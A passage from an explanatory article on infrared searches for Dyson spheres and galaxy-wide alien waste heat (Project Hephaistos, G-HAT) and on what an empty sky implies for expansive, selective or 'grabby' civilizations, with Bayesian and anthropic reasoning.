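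About 320,000 of the stars appeared at both of WISE's longest wavelengths, and 11,243 of those resembled one of the team's model spheres. The team removed stars in nebulae, stars that seemed young or variable, and faint detections, which left 368. They inspected the images by eye and rejected 328 because of light from neighbouring objects and 33 for other reasons. The remaining seven were all M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars.

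In the project's third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the seven candidates are otherwise ordinary, mature stars, which makes the dust disc of a young star an unlikely explanation. A dusty galaxy far behind the star was a more promising explanation, because WISE can't separate objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the candidates. M dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves for long, whereas galaxies with active black holes often do.

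In 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope, which resolves much finer detail than WISE, observed two of the other candidates. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the project's fourth paper, report a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometres, candidate D's star supplied only about 2 percent of the light that WISE had attributed to it. A Dyson sphere would have been too small to see separately from its star, so the excess infrared light can't come from one.

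| Candidate | Evidence as of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A | Radio source about 5 arcseconds away, which suggests a background galaxy |
| B | Radio source 0.4 arcseconds away, and strong evidence of contamination |
| C | Second object 3.5 arcseconds away, and strong evidence of contamination |
| D | Webb found a background galaxy |
| E | Webb found a background galaxy |
| F | No obvious sign of contamination |
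| G | Radio source about 5 arcseconds away, probably a background galaxy |

Most of the evidence on candidates A, B, C and F comes from *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), which compared older images and positions. That comparison showed no obvious contamination for F, but this is weak support for a Dyson sphere, because it showed none for D or E either.

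Suazo and colleagues had expected few such coincidences. By their figures, a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of about 12 stars in a million, which gives two or three cases among the roughly 200,000 stars they counted as detected at long wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have been detected at those wavelengths only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars instead gives about 60 cases. That figure is too high, since other steps in the search would have ruled out many of them, but Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

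If a search of N objects finds nothing, the share of such objects that have what it was looking for is below about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. If none of the seven candidates is a Dyson sphere, and the search would have found every sphere of the kind it was designed to detect, then fewer than one star in 1.7 million has one. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so it could still contain 60,000 spheres. The actual upper limit is higher, because the search would have rejected some real spheres, such as those with panels large enough to make the star flicker.

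### Whole galaxies

A civilization that spread to most of a galaxy's stars would be detectable from much further away. Ships travelling at a hundredth to a thousandth of the speed of light could cross a galaxy in 10 to 100 million years, which is short compared with a galaxy's age. We would therefore expect almost every galaxy to be either untouched or fully settled.

The Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies (G-HAT) survey used WISE to examine about 100,000 galaxies. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) reported that none turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into mid-infrared light, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared that they could have turned more than 50 percent. These are upper limits because they count infrared light that could be natural as waste heat. One of the 50, Arp 220, is a well-known galaxy full of dust and new stars. By the 3/N rule, fewer than about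 one galaxy in 33,000 has a civilization using more than 85 percent of the galaxy's starlight, but the survey would have missed a civilization using 30 percent.

*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) gives much lower limits of 1.7 to 2.9 percent, based on about 20,000 galaxies. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), of the G-HAT team, object that it calculates these percentages from the Milky Way's luminosity instead of each galaxy's own. The paper also excludes galaxies whose infrared colours suggest intense star formation or an active black hole, but a heavily engineered galaxy could have similar colours.

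In August 2026 Curtis and colleagues published a more careful analysis of 129 nearby galaxies. They modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, from its brightness at 24 wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. To test the method, they added artificial waste heat to the data. They could detect a civilization using 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in old galaxies where few stars are forming, but in dusty spirals it had to be using about 20 percent. None of the galaxies was better explained with Dyson spheres than without them. After allowing for detections they might have missed, the team concluded that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have a civilization using a quarter of the starlight.

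Active black holes are the hardest natural source to rule out. The galaxy M77 has one, and when the team allowed for Dyson spheres there, the model attributed 18 percent of the starlight to the spheres. Leaving out the galaxy's centre reduced this to 10 percent, with a large uncertainty. Waste heat from a galaxy-wide civilization should be distributed like the stars rather than concentrated in the centre.

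The astronomer Brian Lacki looked for much colder civilizations in 2016, using data from the Planck satellite. Among about 3 million galaxies, he found none that was completely enclosed and radiating just above the temperature of empty space. In 2019 he pointed out that a civilization might prefer dim stars, which are more numerous and last much longer than bright ones. A few bright stars produce most of a galaxy's light, so such a civilization could occupy most of the galaxy's planetary systems and still leave most of the galaxy's energy unused.

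These searches can detect only enormous energy use. A tenth of the Sun's output is 2 trillion times humanity's present power use, so a civilization could use a billion times as much power as we do without appearing in any of them.

### Why might the sky look empty?

One possible explanation is that technological civilizations are extremely rare. If so, better telescopes should keep finding no technology of any kind, and finding even one modest civilization nearby would be strong evidence against this explanation.

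Another possibility is that civilizations are common but destroy themselves early. We would then expect no galaxy-wide energy use, but perhaps many short-lived traces, such as industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere. Vidal and colleagues note that some technology could also remain detectable long after its builders died out.

Under Haqq-Misra and Baum's sustainability solution, rapid growth can't last on a galactic scale, so civilizations that attempted it have collapsed, while slower-growing ones may still exist. Our failure to detect other civilizations would then be evidence against sustained rapid growth, not against intelligent life. Any surviving civilizations would occupy single planets or small groups of systems and use moderate amounts of energy for a very long time. They would be hard to find. Kopparapu and colleagues calculate that an 8-metre space telescope would need several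 hundred hours to detect solar panels covering 23 percent of the land on an Earth-like planet 33 light-years away.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer and philosopher, proposed in 2008 that advanced civilizations resemble compact city-states more than empires, because they would gain more from using resources well in one place than from holding territory. If he is right, we would expect a few intense, efficient sites and no settled galaxies. Even if such a civilization used all its star's light, it would add only about a hundred-billionth to its galaxy's waste heat, so only a search of individual stars could find it. Transcension and aestivation would also leave galaxies looking natural.

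Not all of these possibilities involve selective use. A civilization that stops growing because it would otherwise collapse, or because reaching other stars takes too many resources, isn't passing up anything it would benefit from taking. Telescope observations can't show whether a civilization stopped by necessity or by choice. Explanations based on restraint also have to hold for nearly every civilization, since a single exception might fill a galaxy.

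In 2021 Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed that some civilizations expand so fast that we would rarely see them before they arrived. They called these civilizations "grabby". In their model, grabby civilizations spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there. If one starts D light-years away and expands at a fraction v of the speed of light, its light reaches us after D years and its ships after D/v years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we could see it for a fraction

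1 − v

of the time between its start and its arrival. At half the speed of light that is half the time, and at nine-tenths it is a tenth.

Hanson and his colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and could reach us in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so a survey of 100,000 galaxies would probably not include any civilization's origin. If these civilizations expanded more slowly and changed their regions only subtly, their model predicts that astronomers should find large circular arcs in the sky.

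The grabby aliens model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history, even though many stars will last for trillions of years. In the model, new civilizations have to appear early because grabby ones later take all the room. If only planets of fairly short-lived stars can support intelligent life, humanity may not be especially early, and the model loses much of its support.

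### What an empty sky is evidence for

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change our beliefs. Compare two hypotheses: that civilizations are expansive and use most of the energy they can reach, or that they are selective and use too little for us to detect. Then

odds after = odds before × P(empty sky if selective) / P(empty sky if expansive)

If civilizations use resources selectively, astronomers would certainly see no sign of them. If civilizations keep expanding their use of resources, astronomers would see no sign of them only if none had arisen in the region searched. The probability of that is about e^(−n), where n is the number of civilizations expected to have arisen there.

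Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If n is 5, an empty sky has a probability of 0.7 percent under the expansive hypothesis, so observing one raises the odds to about 148 to 1 in favour of selective use. If n is 0.01, that probability is 99 percent and the odds hardly change, because we would have expected an empty sky under either hypothesis.

Nobody knows n, so the calculation has to include two possibilities, labeled "common" (n = 5) and "rare" (n = 0.01) in the table.

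| Chance that civilizations are common, before the search | Chance that they are selective, after an empty sky | Chance that they are common, after an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 99% | 98% | 98% |

In the middle row, the lack of detections raises the chance of selective use from 50 to 67 percent and the chance that civilizations are rare from 50 to 66 percent. It strongly supports selective use only for someone who already had good reason to think civilizations were common.

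Even if civilizations are common, early death would explain an empty sky just as well as selective energy use would. Suppose that expansion, selective use and early death start out equally likely. An empty sky then almost rules out expansion but leaves the other two at about 50 percent each.

A mixture of civilizations is also possible. If a share q of them is expansive, finding none implies, with 95 percent confidence, that

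q × n < 3

If the searched region contains 1,000 civilizations, fewer than 0.3 percent of them could be expansive, but if it contains only two, both could be. Hanson and his colleagues similarly conclude from their own model that if grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones, either fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations become grabby, or we shouldn't expect our galaxy ever to have had another quiet civilization.

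### How our own position affects the inference

The absence of a civilization that has taken over the Milky Way is weaker evidence about other civilizations than it seems. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. But Wright and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be able to exist only in a galaxy that no earlier civilization had filled, so if one had taken over the Milky Way, we might not be here to observe it.

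Suppose that 1,000 galaxies would each produce a civilization like ours unless an earlier one took over the galaxy first. If early civilizations are expansive, they take over 900 of the galaxies, and civilizations like ours arise in the other 100. If early civilizations are selective, civilizations like ours arise in all 1,000. In both cases, every civilization like ours finds that no earlier one has taken over its galaxy.

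Philosophers disagree about what the newcomers should infer. Some consider only what a newcomer would see, which is the same under both hypotheses, so the odds don't change. Others give more weight to hypotheses on which there are more newcomers, which multiplies the odds of selective use over expansion by ten. This weighting also favours the hypothesis that civilizations are common.

Other galaxies provide better evidence, because a civilization that stayed in a distant galaxy would not have prevented humans from evolving. In this example, expansive civilizations would have filled 90 percent of galaxies. If they used a quarter of the starlight, the G-HAT team should have found waste heat in about 100 of its 129 galaxies, but it found none. This result might not rule out grabby civilizations, because they would spread from one galaxy to the next and prevent new civilizations from arising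 wherever they went. Finding no waste heat would be weaker evidence against them the closer they travelled to the speed of light.
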